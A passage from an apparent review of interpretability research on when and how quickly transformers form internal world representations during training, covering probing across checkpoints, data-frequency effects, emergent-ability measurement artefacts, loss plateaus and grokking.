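In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) directly compared the quality of the representation with the loss. They generated training sequences from small random processes with hidden states. A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows how the process works, assigns to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far.

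In their main example, the process has three states and emits the tokens A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its state with a probability of 90% or moves to one of the others with 5% each. It then emits the new state's own token 85% of the time and each of the other two 7.5% of the time. Let η be the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token x. After token x, the new belief state is

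η′ = η T(x) / sum(η T(x))

where the sum adds up the entries of the row, so that the new probabilities total one. For token A, the table is

| From state | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

An observer who starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and sees A computes η T(A) = (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). Dividing by the sum, 0.333, gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The earlier A still affects the belief because the process seldom changes state.

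A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. Each token moves every possible belief into a smaller region of the triangle, and the next token does the same to the result. The beliefs that can occur therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

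Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on such sequences and fitted a linear regression from its 64 final activations to the three probabilities. On the finished network, the predicted points reproduced the fractal. Across successive checkpoints, the pattern took shape gradually, and the regression error fell as the loss fell. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations. The correct beliefs and the set of possible inputs are the same at every checkpoint, so these scores do not have the problem of the early robot readings.

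The same link between loss and regression error appeared for a second process, in which many of the 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token. The network still represented these belief states differently. Distances between the representations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. However, the information was spread over several layers, so a regression on any single layer recovered it poorly. Probing only the last layer at each checkpoint could therefore have suggested that this representation never formed.

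A representation can also keep becoming more accurate after its form has settled. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports an experiment with five independent hidden processes. The beliefs about them fit into 10 dimensions if the network represents each process separately, but need 242 if it represents all combinations jointly. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell to about 10 and then barely changed, while the loss and the error for each process kept falling slowly for a long time. Park's map may have developed similarly, with its outline fixed early and its details improving later.

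### One network can have several dates

Parts of a world representation may form at different times, even within a single run. Beckmann and colleagues found that a Manhattan taxi network's representations of the legal turns and of the direction to the destination matured before it could locate the taxi precisely. Researchers probing for legal turns would therefore date the representation earlier than those probing for intersections.

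When a representation appears to form can also depend on which layer is probed. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes six-layer transformers trained on records of an agent moving through a grid world towards a series of unstated goals. Averaged over ten networks, linear probes for the current goal improved from about 30% to 50% accuracy around the middle layers. Near the output, the probes did worse on networks trained for more than 100,000 updates. Probing only near the output could therefore suggest that the network was losing its representation of the goals, when it may still have represented them in earlier layers.

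### Othello and chess

No published study appears to probe an Othello or chess network at successive training checkpoints. Li and colleagues, Karvonen, and Balogh and Jelasity all fitted their board probes to finished networks. Karvonen found that the board was most readable at the sixth layer of an 8-layer chess network, and that a 16-layer network needed 12 layers to reach similar accuracy. These results show how far through a trained network's layers the board is computed, which doesn't establish when the network learned to compute it.

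The closest evidence comes from *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which tracks one network's move probabilities during training. In the paper's example position, the network first learned to move only its own pieces. More generally, it learned to produce one legal move on familiar kinds of board, then on unfamiliar ones, and finally to give high probability to all the legal moves. Most of the change came early in training. The researchers did not probe the activations, so these results do not show when the board representation formed.

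Othello would be a good setting for studying when the representation forms, because researchers could use the same test games at every checkpoint. An accuracy curve alone would not distinguish learning which player placed each disc from learning which discs have since changed colour, but Garg's baseline, which ignores flips, would help to separate these two stages.

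## When does it form in language models trained on web text?

Every random Othello game gives a network practice at all the rules, so the number of updates is a fair measure of how much practice it has had. Web text covers some facts far more often than others. It often mentions Paris with France but seldom mentions a star with its constellation, so partway through training, a language model has had thousands of chances to learn some facts and only a handful to learn others. Whether a representation has formed might depend on training time (how much text the model has read so far) or on exposure (how often that text mentioned the fact).

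*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that how often a relation's subjects and objects appear together in the training data is a better predictor of whether a model represents that relation linearly than how long the model has trained.

### From France to Paris in one linear step

They studied relations such as "country to capital", in which each subject (France) has an object (Paris). Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Let s be the activations for "France" at a middle layer, and o the final activations at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "Paris". Many layers lie between the two, so o depends on s through a complicated function F. The relation counts as linear if one weighted sum can stand in for F, whatever the country:

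o ≈ Ws + b

Merullo and colleagues calculated W from the model itself, using a method from earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, whereas a probe would fit W to the right answers. The table of derivatives ∂F/∂s records how each number in o responds to a small change in each number in s. W is the average of this table over eight example subjects, and b is the average of F(s) − (∂F/∂s)s.

If the approximation is good, it also works backwards. Suppose a prompt about Miles Davis leads to the answer "trumpet", and o′ is the final vector from another prompt, which leads to "guitar". The change to s that should produce "guitar" is

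Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

where W⁺ is a pseudoinverse, the closest equivalent of dividing by W. The causality score is the share of such edits that produce the intended answer. Merullo and colleagues treat a score above 0.9 as nearly perfect linearity.

This is an intervention, like the edits to Othello boards, so a high score means the edited activations affect the answer. But the score concerns separate facts, so a model could pass the test for capitals without arranging the countries on anything like a map.

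### Counting exposures

The test requires a count of how often each fact had appeared in the training text by a given checkpoint. This is possible with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes checkpoints and the training text in its original order. Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens of this text for the roughly 10,000 subjects and objects in 24 relations. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. A text can mention France and Paris without calling Paris the capital, so the count only approximates how often the fact is stated.

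In the OLMo model with 7 billion weights, relations were nearly linear on average once their subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 4,000 for the OLMo model with 1 billion weights and about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. The GPT-J estimate is based only on the finished network and counts for the whole training set.

The two OLMo models learned from the same collection of text, so if a relation appears in it at a steady rate, the smaller model must train on about four times as much text before its representation of the relation becomes linear. This suggests a link between model size and training time, but three models are too few to establish it, as Merullo and colleagues point out.

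### Telling exposure from training time

For a single relation, exposure and training time rise together. If a typical subject and object co-occur f times per billion tokens, then after t billion tokens the count is

n = f × t

and nobody can tell which of n and t matters. Comparing relations with different values of f separates them. Suppose that f is 25 for a common relation and 1.2 for a rare one. The common relation reaches 1,000 co-occurrences after 40 billion tokens, and the rare one after about 830 billion. If training time decides, both should become linear at about the same checkpoint. If exposure decides, they should do so almost 800 billion tokens apart.

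Merullo and colleagues tested eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, and their results support exposure as the explanation. Relations above the threshold already had high causality scores at 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training. Across relations, the score correlated at 0.82 with the number of subject-object co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for the object. The relation between stars and constellations scored only 0.44 in the finished 7-billion-parameter model, where a typical pair had co-occurred about 21 times. At that rate, a typical pair would need about 95 trillion tokens of training to reach 1,000 co-occurrences.

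The model nevertheless named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples. A model with a low causality score can therefore still have the fact, perhaps stored in a form that no single weighted sum can capture.

Common relations may also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. Many common relations concern countries, which form a short list of well-known names, and such relations could be easier to represent linearly at any frequency. Ruling this out would require retraining the same model with some facts made rarer or moved later in training. Merullo and colleagues lacked the resources to do this and make no causal claim.

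The threshold is also approximate. It applies to the average count over all pairs in a relation, which a few very common pairs can raise even if the rest are rare. Linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, so they can also form below it. The paper's conclusion makes the stronger claim that relations below the threshold do not become linear, which the evidence doesn't establish.

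Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict frequencies from the linearity measures. For objects in relations left out of the fitting, their prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. When they fitted the method on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J, it succeeded for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a prediction from the model's confidence and accuracy. The method did much worse at predicting co-occurrences, the quantity behind the thresholds. When fitted on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the average frequency.

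### Facts that a text states for itself

Some facts, such as the capital of France, stay the same across texts, but a story can introduce its own, much as each Othello game produces its own board. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) studies how a model finds facts introduced in the text. The prompt lists facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about what one of the people eats. The model could represent the question by the person's name or by the relevant fact's position in the list, such as "second".

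Let h be the activations at the end of the question. Zhou's hypothesis is that

h = c + aₚ + ε

where c depends on the list, aₚ depends only on the position p of the fact in the list, and ε is a small remainder. Switching from a question about the first person to one about the second then changes h by a₂ − a₁. If we swap the two facts and ask the same two questions again, the change becomes a₁ − a₂, which points the opposite way. If the model represented the question by name, the swap would make no difference. The cosine between the two changes is therefore close to −1 for order of mention and close to +1 for names.

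Zhou ran this test on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. In the table below, order of mention explains a share R² of the variation between questions about a list, at the best layer. For the last two columns, Zhou took the average change in activations from one position to another, added it at one middle layer while the model processed a new prompt, and counted how often the model answered with the fact at the new position.

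| Tokens read | Correct answers (%) | Cosine after the swap | R² | Redirected by the average change (%) | Redirected by a random change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 17 billion | 24.9 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 16.3 | 16.0 |
| 42 billion | 50.0 | −0.61 | 0.52 | 25.1 | 14.6 |
| 210 billion | 67.4 | −0.74 | 0.74 | 50.1 | 9.3 |
| 839 billion | 86.1 | −0.56 | 0.62 | 21.7 | 4.6 |
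| 3.9 trillion | 89.2 | −0.59 | 0.66 | 14.6 | 2.5 |
| Released model | 92.4 | −0.78 | 0.71 | 33.1 | 1.8 |

The model had switched from names to order of mention by 42 billion tokens, or about 1% of the run. Some of this organisation was present before the model could use it. At 17 billion tokens, order of mention already accounted for 29% of the variation, but the model was no more accurate than guessing among the four foods. Adding the average change at that checkpoint also had no more effect than adding a random one.

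The layers involved settled much later. In the released model, the average change can redirect the answer in one group of layers. In a later group, only a complete set of activations copied from another prompt can do so, and in a third group, later still, the activations already carry the answer. All three groups first appeared together at 839 billion tokens, and only the released model has them in one unbroken sequence. Zhou assigned layers to groups using fixed cutoffs and a fairly small set of prompts, so some changes between checkpoints may be noise.

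The shift between layers also explains why the fifth column falls after 210 billion tokens. Even when Zhou inserted the model's own activations for the other question into the middle layer, the edit redirected 56% of answers at 416 billion tokens, 24% at 3.9 trillion and 62% in the released model.

Order of mention is a position in the text, so these results show when the model learns a way to find facts about Petra and Freya more than when it forms a representation of the scene itself. The results also don't separate the effect of exposure from that of training time, because almost any text gives the model practice at looking back to an earlier statement.

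### When the probe score stops rising

Once a probe is almost always right, its accuracy can't show further improvement in the model's representations. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports this problem in 37 checkpoints from the first 76 billion tokens of OLMo-2 1B's training. The probes had to separate morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy reached 94% after 4,000 updates, or about 8 billion tokens, and was only 95% after 36,000.

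Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and looked for the smallest noise level, σ, that pushed the probe's accuracy below 60%. Between updates 4,000 and 36,000, the average σ fell from 18.3 to 4.7. The representation seemed to become more fragile while the probe's accuracy without noise stayed the same.

The size of the activations explains most of this fall. A linear probe chooses between two answers by the sign of w · x + b, and noise of size σ typically changes this sum by about σ|w|. An answer is therefore likely to flip when σ approaches

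|w · x + b| / |w|

which is the distance from x to the boundary between the two answers. If all the activations shrink to a quarter of their size, this distance does too. A quarter of the noise is then enough, even though the probe can tell the sentences apart as well as before. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to the same average size in every layer and checkpoint, the critical noise level hardly moved, going from 13.8 to 15.0.

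The corrected figures provide little evidence that robustness kept changing after accuracy levelled off. Comparisons between checkpoints at a single layer also seem to need the correction, although Reblitz-Richardson regards the original noise levels as safe for that purpose. The uncorrected noise level fell in early, middle and late layers, and rescaling removed the fall, so the activations must have shrunk during training.

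The same checkpoints show how far the apparent date depends on the test. These are the first updates at which average probe accuracy reached 70%, with the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the words in each sentence and no network:

| What the probe had to detect | First update at 70% | Accuracy from words alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | 1,000 | 86 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,000 | 80 |
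| Moral meaning that depends on several words | 5,000 | 63 |
| Correct grammar | 6,000 | 59 |

The probes reached 70% sooner on tests where more of the answer can be predicted from the words alone. On the first two tests, the words alone are enough to score above 70%, so reaching that level is not evidence that the network had learned anything beyond vocabulary.

A stricter version of the third test gives better evidence. It uses pairs such as lying to "protect" a brother and lying to "humiliate" him. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared with them almost none of the words that determine the answer. Accuracy rose from 55% to about 82% by update 9,000 (19 billion tokens), while a classifier based on words stayed near 60%. The network had learned to combine the words within the first 1% of its training run.

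Other models also show flat probe scores. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) reports linear probe scores close to 0.8 at both the first and last of eleven checkpoints of Apertus, a model with 8 billion weights. Another of its measures fell over training in OLMo 3 but rose in Apertus, so a pattern seen in one training run may not hold in others.

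### Three phases, and a catalogue of topics

Some checkpoint studies track the overall shape of the activations instead of testing for a particular fact. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the activations of OLMo and Pythia models spread over. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective number of directions is

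exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with a quarter of the variance each give a value of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the value is about 1.2.

This number went through three phases in models with 160 million to 12 billion weights:

- In the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate is still rising, the activations collapse onto a few directions and the models produce repetitive text.
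- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the number of directions grows two- to threefold. The models' predictions come to resemble the statistics of short phrases in the training text.
- In the "compression-seeking" phase, the variance concentrates in fewer directions again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, comes in this phase.

The number of directions does not measure what they represent, so a model could gain a map of the world and lose some other structure while the number stayed the same. The largest directions, which affect the number most, also seem to matter little for answering questions. Removing the top ten from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on a set of science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%, but keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. Li, Agrawal and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational, so the rise in factual answers does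 not show that compression causes models to learn facts.

The theoretical analysis fits the case for exposure. In a simplified linear model, training separates frequent tokens from one another first and rare tokens later. The compression phase disappears if all tokens are equally common, or if the model has as many directions as tokens. But the analysis covers only single tokens, and a fact such as the capital of France links at least two.

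Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, looked for topics in 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for exam questions. This network describes each set of activations with a few entries from a learned dictionary. Another language model labeled each entry, for example as "Newton's Laws Applications". Fewer than 3% of the entries were active during the first 1,000 training updates, and more than 99% were by the end. The share rose most between updates 30,000 and 40,000, by 56 percentage points, just after falling by 32 points. Entries for physics, mathematics and law became active earlier than those for history, biology and chemistry.

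These dates are doubtful because Sawmya and colleagues trained the dictionary only on the last checkpoint. Like any fixed probe, it can miss a topic that the model represented along different directions earlier in training. The curve may show when the activations began to resemble their final form, and the sudden drop may be a temporary change of directions with no loss of knowledge. The labels are also loose; the entry closest to "history" is "Social Dynamics and Influence". Even with perfect labels, an active history entry would show only that the model recognises a history question, not that it represents when anything happened.

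### Places and dates

No published study appears to have tracked how a language model's representations of the locations of places or the dates of events develop during training. Gurnee and Tegmark probed finished models. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes for coordinates at each layer, which show where in the network the information is but not when it formed.

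The Pythia models would suit such a study, since Gurnee and Tegmark have already probed the finished versions and the checkpoints are public. A researcher could fit a new probe to the same place names at every checkpoint. Because the names do not change, Garg's spelling baseline would stay the same, and any rise above it would be due to training. The researcher could then test the role of exposure by grouping the places by how often the training text mentions them. If exposure determines how well the probe does on a place, common and rare places should follow the same curve when the probe's scores are plotted against mentions, but different curves when they are plotted against training tokens.

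Exposures would be harder to count for a town's location than they were for capitals. Texts rarely give a town's coordinates, so the model has to infer its position from the rivers, roads and larger cities mentioned near its name. A sentence about Lyon may help the model place a suburb that the sentence never mentions. The threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences for facts such as capitals is therefore a poor guide to how much text a model needs to place a town.

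## Does it appear suddenly or gradually?

A claim that a network learned suddenly can refer to its loss, its behaviour or its representation of the world. The loss is the average error over all the network's predictions, while behaviour is performance on a particular task, such as making legal moves. In Jin and Rinard's robot experiments and Park's city-map experiments, the representation formed as a loss plateau ended. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, that behaviour and internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly.

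A model can change suddenly even when its overall loss curve looks smooth. Barez and colleagues give the example of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict whatever followed it. Olsson and colleagues (2022) saw these heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, models abruptly became better at using long contexts, but the overall loss showed only a small bump. In some controlled experiments, by contrast, many heads improved gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp change in behaviour.

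### How a measure can create a jump

Suppose a probe reads each of the 64 squares of a board correctly with probability p, and its errors on different squares are independent. It then reads the whole board correctly with probability p⁶⁴:

| Accuracy per square | Average number of wrong squares | Whole boards correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 0.999 | 0.064 | 94% |

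If accuracy per square rises by one percentage point at each checkpoint, the step from 90% to 91% raises the share of fully correct boards by about a tenth of a percentage point, while the step from 98% to 99% raises it from 27% to 53%. A graph of that share would therefore stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply, even though the probe improved at a constant rate.

Real errors bunch together in some positions instead of occurring independently. Walker and Lyons's one-layer chess transformer got 95.8% of its labels right. At that accuracy, the formula predicts that 4% of positions would be entirely correct, but the true figure was 26.7%. The formula exaggerates the effect here, but the score for whole positions still leaves out most of what the network had learned.

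*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used the same reasoning to question claims about larger language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had used "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. For example, the accuracy of GPT-3 models on arithmetic jumped with model size when a four- or five-digit answer counted only if every digit was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size.

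Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a hundred questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the jumps that other researchers had found on these tests appeared under just two measures. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. With two options, a rise in the right one's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score on the second measure from 0 to 1. Legal-move error has the same kind of threshold because it depends only on the network's top move.

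Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that every jump is an artefact. Their experiments compare models of different sizes, so they do not show how an ability develops within one training run.

### Jumps that survive a smooth measure

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on checkpoints, using two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Along with accuracy, it measured the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level.

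This is good evidence that the threshold does not come from scoring answers as right or wrong. However, a score that starts to rise at a certain loss produces a bend in the curve, which is less sudden than a jump. The bend could also mark when the model learned to answer multiple-choice questions rather than when it learned the facts.

Another reply comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which compares networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes their starting weights and other chance elements of training. The researchers trained the networks to add numbers, then tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. They scored each network by its largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes smoothly if the individual losses do. The scores still fell into separate clusters, so the networks tended either to learn the method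 or to fail.

When scores cluster at two levels, both averages and single training runs can mislead. Suppose every network scores either 10% or 90%, and the share that score 90% rises from one in ten to nine in ten as the networks get larger. The average score then rises smoothly from 18% to 82%, although no network scores in between. A researcher who trains only one network of each size would see a jump, at a size that depends partly on luck.

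Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Neither shows which jumps in behaviour reflect an equally sudden change inside the network.

### Progress during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked inside small transformers while their loss was barely falling. Their main task was a moving sum. The network reads 16 numbers from 1 to 16 and has to output

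y₁ = x₁

yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17

where "mod 17" means the remainder after division by 17. If the input starts with 3, 5, 16, the output starts with 3, 8, 4. The network had one layer with one attention head, and every update used 256 new examples, so it could not succeed by memorising.

The network soon learned to copy the first number but got most of the others wrong. Within about 50 updates, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the output that followed. Its activations at different output positions also became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The loss then stayed nearly flat until it suddenly dropped.

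During the plateau, the attention head was already learning where to look. Let Aᵢⱼ be the attention that output i gives to token j. Gopalani and Hu measured

progress = Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over the relevant pairs / Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs

where the relevant pairs link each output to the one or two numbers it depends on. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and a noticeable part of the rise came between updates 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved.

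The task itself may explain why better attention did not immediately reduce the loss. A network that has information about only one of the two numbers in a sum can rule out just one of the 17 possible remainders, so its predictions are little better than guesses until it has information about both.

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention controls the length of the plateau by changing the attention during training. When they multiplied the attention to the relevant numbers by ten, the network learned faster and its activations became less alike. When they reduced that attention, the plateau lasted longer. Starting with the attention weights from a fully trained network removed the plateau, but starting with that network's token vectors or its other sub-network did not.

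Similar plateaus occurred when networks had to add numbers of several digits, compute running totals, rearrange a sequence or count how often each item occurred. Plateaus were very brief when the networks only had to copy or reverse a sequence. The partial solutions also varied by task. When adding numbers, for example, the networks first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1.

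The evidence from language models is narrower. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the activations at different output positions became nearly parallel within a few updates. In OLMo-2 7B, their similarity fell from about 0.93 at update 150 to 0.43 at update 600. These checks confirm the early repetitive phase, but they do not show attention improving while the loss stays flat. Gopalani and Hu also measured attention rather than a world state.

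Othello might produce a less pronounced plateau than the moving sum, because partial knowledge of the board is useful. The one-layer Othello network usually found a legal move even though it got several squares wrong per board. Each improvement in the board representation could therefore reduce the loss a little, though no one appears to have tested this during training.

### Grokking and progress measures

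The idea of hidden progress comes from earlier work on grokking. A network groks when it quickly learns to answer its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. The standard task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. The network trains on the same set of sums many times.

Barez and colleagues describe how Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method inside such a network, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network treats numbers as angles on a circle, where going all the way round returns to the start, just as remainders do. It can then combine two numbers a and b with identities such as

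cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w sets how far each step goes round the circle. Once they knew the method, the researchers could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a number, computed from a network's internals, that changes continuously as a mechanism forms and can reveal it before behaviour improves.

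The general method developed gradually, while the network still relied on memorised answers and accuracy on new sums remained low. Accuracy jumped when the general method became dominant and the network lost the memorised solution.

This is strong evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can follow gradual internal change. It is less useful for predicting a sudden change, because the researchers derived their measure from the finished network and then applied it to earlier checkpoints. The measure could also miss an earlier solution that worked differently, as could a probe fitted only at the end of training.

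Grokking may also be a poor guide to networks trained on large collections of games or text. It involves many passes over a small data set, which gives the network time to memorise the answers first. Othello-GPT's low error, by contrast, did not come from memorising games. Barez and colleagues say that no one has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to large language models.

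### Errors that rise before they fall

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report a sudden change in a network with 3.6 million weights. They trained it to predict the next character in about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare and repeated the run with five random seeds. At each checkpoint, they had it generate text and counted a word as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training text.

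The number of different incorrect words peaked at around step 250 and then fell sharply. At about the same time, the average length of correct words rose from 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The training and validation losses showed no such abrupt change. Hong and Hong compare the abrupt change to a phase transition in physics, in which a system has to pass through a less stable state before it settles into a new one.

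The rise in errors is weak evidence for this, because the measure was the number of different incorrect words, not the share of words that were incorrect. Suppose a network writes 1,000 words, and 900 of them are the fragment "th". Those 900 errors count as one incorrect word. If the network later writes 300 different incorrect words, the count rises to 300 although the number of errors has fallen by two-thirds. The peak may therefore show only that the output became less repetitive.

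Their main statistical measure has a similar problem. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and computed

D = variance / mean

For rare, independent events, D is close to 1. Hong and Hong found that D for correct words started near 1 and fell below it, while D for incorrect words started below 1 and rose towards it. They take this as a sign that the network had begun to use correct words in a regular, structured way.

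The same pattern would appear without any structure, if each word were correct with probability q independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window would then have mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so D would be 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, D would fall from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rise from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect ones. This accounts for the overall reversal, but not for a brief return towards 1 that Hong and Hong report for correct words at steps 230 to 250.

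All their measures also come from the same generated text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. If the network always output its top-ranked character, as one part of their description suggests, a tiny change in probability could replace one word with another throughout the text, which would be another threshold effect.

The agreement across five seeds makes it likely that the output changed fairly quickly at a similar point in each run. But the paper uses "steps" and "epochs" interchangeably, so it is unclear how much text the network had been trained on by then. Hong and Hong did not examine activations, so their results are not evidence of a sudden change in the network's representations.

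### Mazes

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to answering the question because it probes a world state at successive training checkpoints. Each network received a list of the open connections between neighbouring squares, in random order, followed by a start and a target, and had to predict the shortest path one square at a time.

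Researchers trained linear probes to read, from a single set of activations just before the path began, whether each side of each maze square had a wall. They followed two networks, a smaller one with about 1.2 million weights trained on corridors without forks, and a larger one with about 9.6 million trained on mazes with forks. Only the larger network developed a clear linear representation of the maze. Its probe accuracy improved most during the periods when its performance rose most sharply.

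Ivanitskiy and colleagues call these changes "grokking-like", but the representation and performance improved together, whereas in grokking the internal mechanism grows while performance on new examples stays low. They describe the evidence that the representation helped cause the improvement as suggestive but incomplete. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), later work by Spies and colleagues, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), found that such networks do use their representation of the maze. This finding supports a causal role for the representation but doesn't show how quickly it forms.

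Average probe accuracy shows gradual change better than the share of perfectly decoded mazes does, but it has to be compared with a baseline. The cells of a 6×6 maze without loops have 144 sides in total. Of these, 24 are on the outer edge and are always walls, and 70 of the other 120 are open. A probe that always answers "wall" on the edge and "open" elsewhere is therefore right 65% of the time. Measuring performance by complete paths can also exaggerate a jump, because one wrong step makes the whole path wrong. On 6×6 mazes with forks, the larger network predicted 98.0% of randomly chosen steps correctly but only 82.4% of complete paths.

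The two networks differed in size, in their mazes and in which tokens they learned to predict, so the comparison cannot show why only one formed the representation. Only one run succeeded, so it is also unclear whether the sharp rise would recur at the same point.

### What a fair test needs

Testing whether a representation forms suddenly requires closely spaced checkpoints, especially early in training. Merullo and colleagues' first OLMo checkpoint came at 41 billion tokens, so they could not have seen a change as early as the formation of induction heads, which is complete by about 5 billion. Jin and Rinard's checkpoints were about 5% of the run apart, so any change that took less time would look like a jump. A logarithmic axis also makes slow changes late in training look abrupt, because it gives the stretch from 100,000 to a million updates the same width as the stretch from 10 to 100.

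The measure should also be continuous. For a board, researchers could average the logarithm of the probability that a newly trained probe gives to the true contents of each square. This score improves when that probability rises from 60% to 70%, even though the probe's top answer stays the same. They could also report accuracy for whole boards, but a jump in that accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the representation appeared suddenly.

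Researchers need several random seeds to tell a regular feature of training from an accident of one run. Barez and colleagues cite work on language models in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially. Researchers should also plot each run separately, because the average of 100 runs can rise smoothly even if every run jumps suddenly at a different time.

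Averaging over facts can hide jumps in the same way. A language model might learn each town's location suddenly, once it has read enough about the town, but R² over tens of thousands of towns would still rise gradually because the model would learn frequently mentioned towns before rarely mentioned ones. Researchers would have to track the prediction error for individual towns across checkpoints to detect such jumps.

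## Does the representation come before the behaviour?

The checkpoint studies disagree about the order. Park could read the coordinates of cities shortly before the network became accurate on angles, while Jin and Rinard's robot representation improved in step with the programs. But "before" has no definite meaning until the experimenter picks a threshold for each curve. Suppose a probe and a network's own answers score as follows, in percent:

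| Updates | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 40 | 55 | 65 | 72 | 78 | 82 |
| Correct answers | 0 | 5 | 30 | 65 | 90 | 95 |

Which comes first here depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 50% for both curves, the probe passes at 2,000 updates and the answers at 4,000, so the representation comes first. With a threshold of 80%, the answers pass at 5,000 and the probe at 6,000, so the order reverses. Using the same threshold for both curves also biases the comparison, because a probe that chooses between two options scores 50% by guessing, whereas a network that has to write out a number scores close to zero. The order is convincing only if it holds over a wide range of thresholds, with each curve measured from its own starting level.

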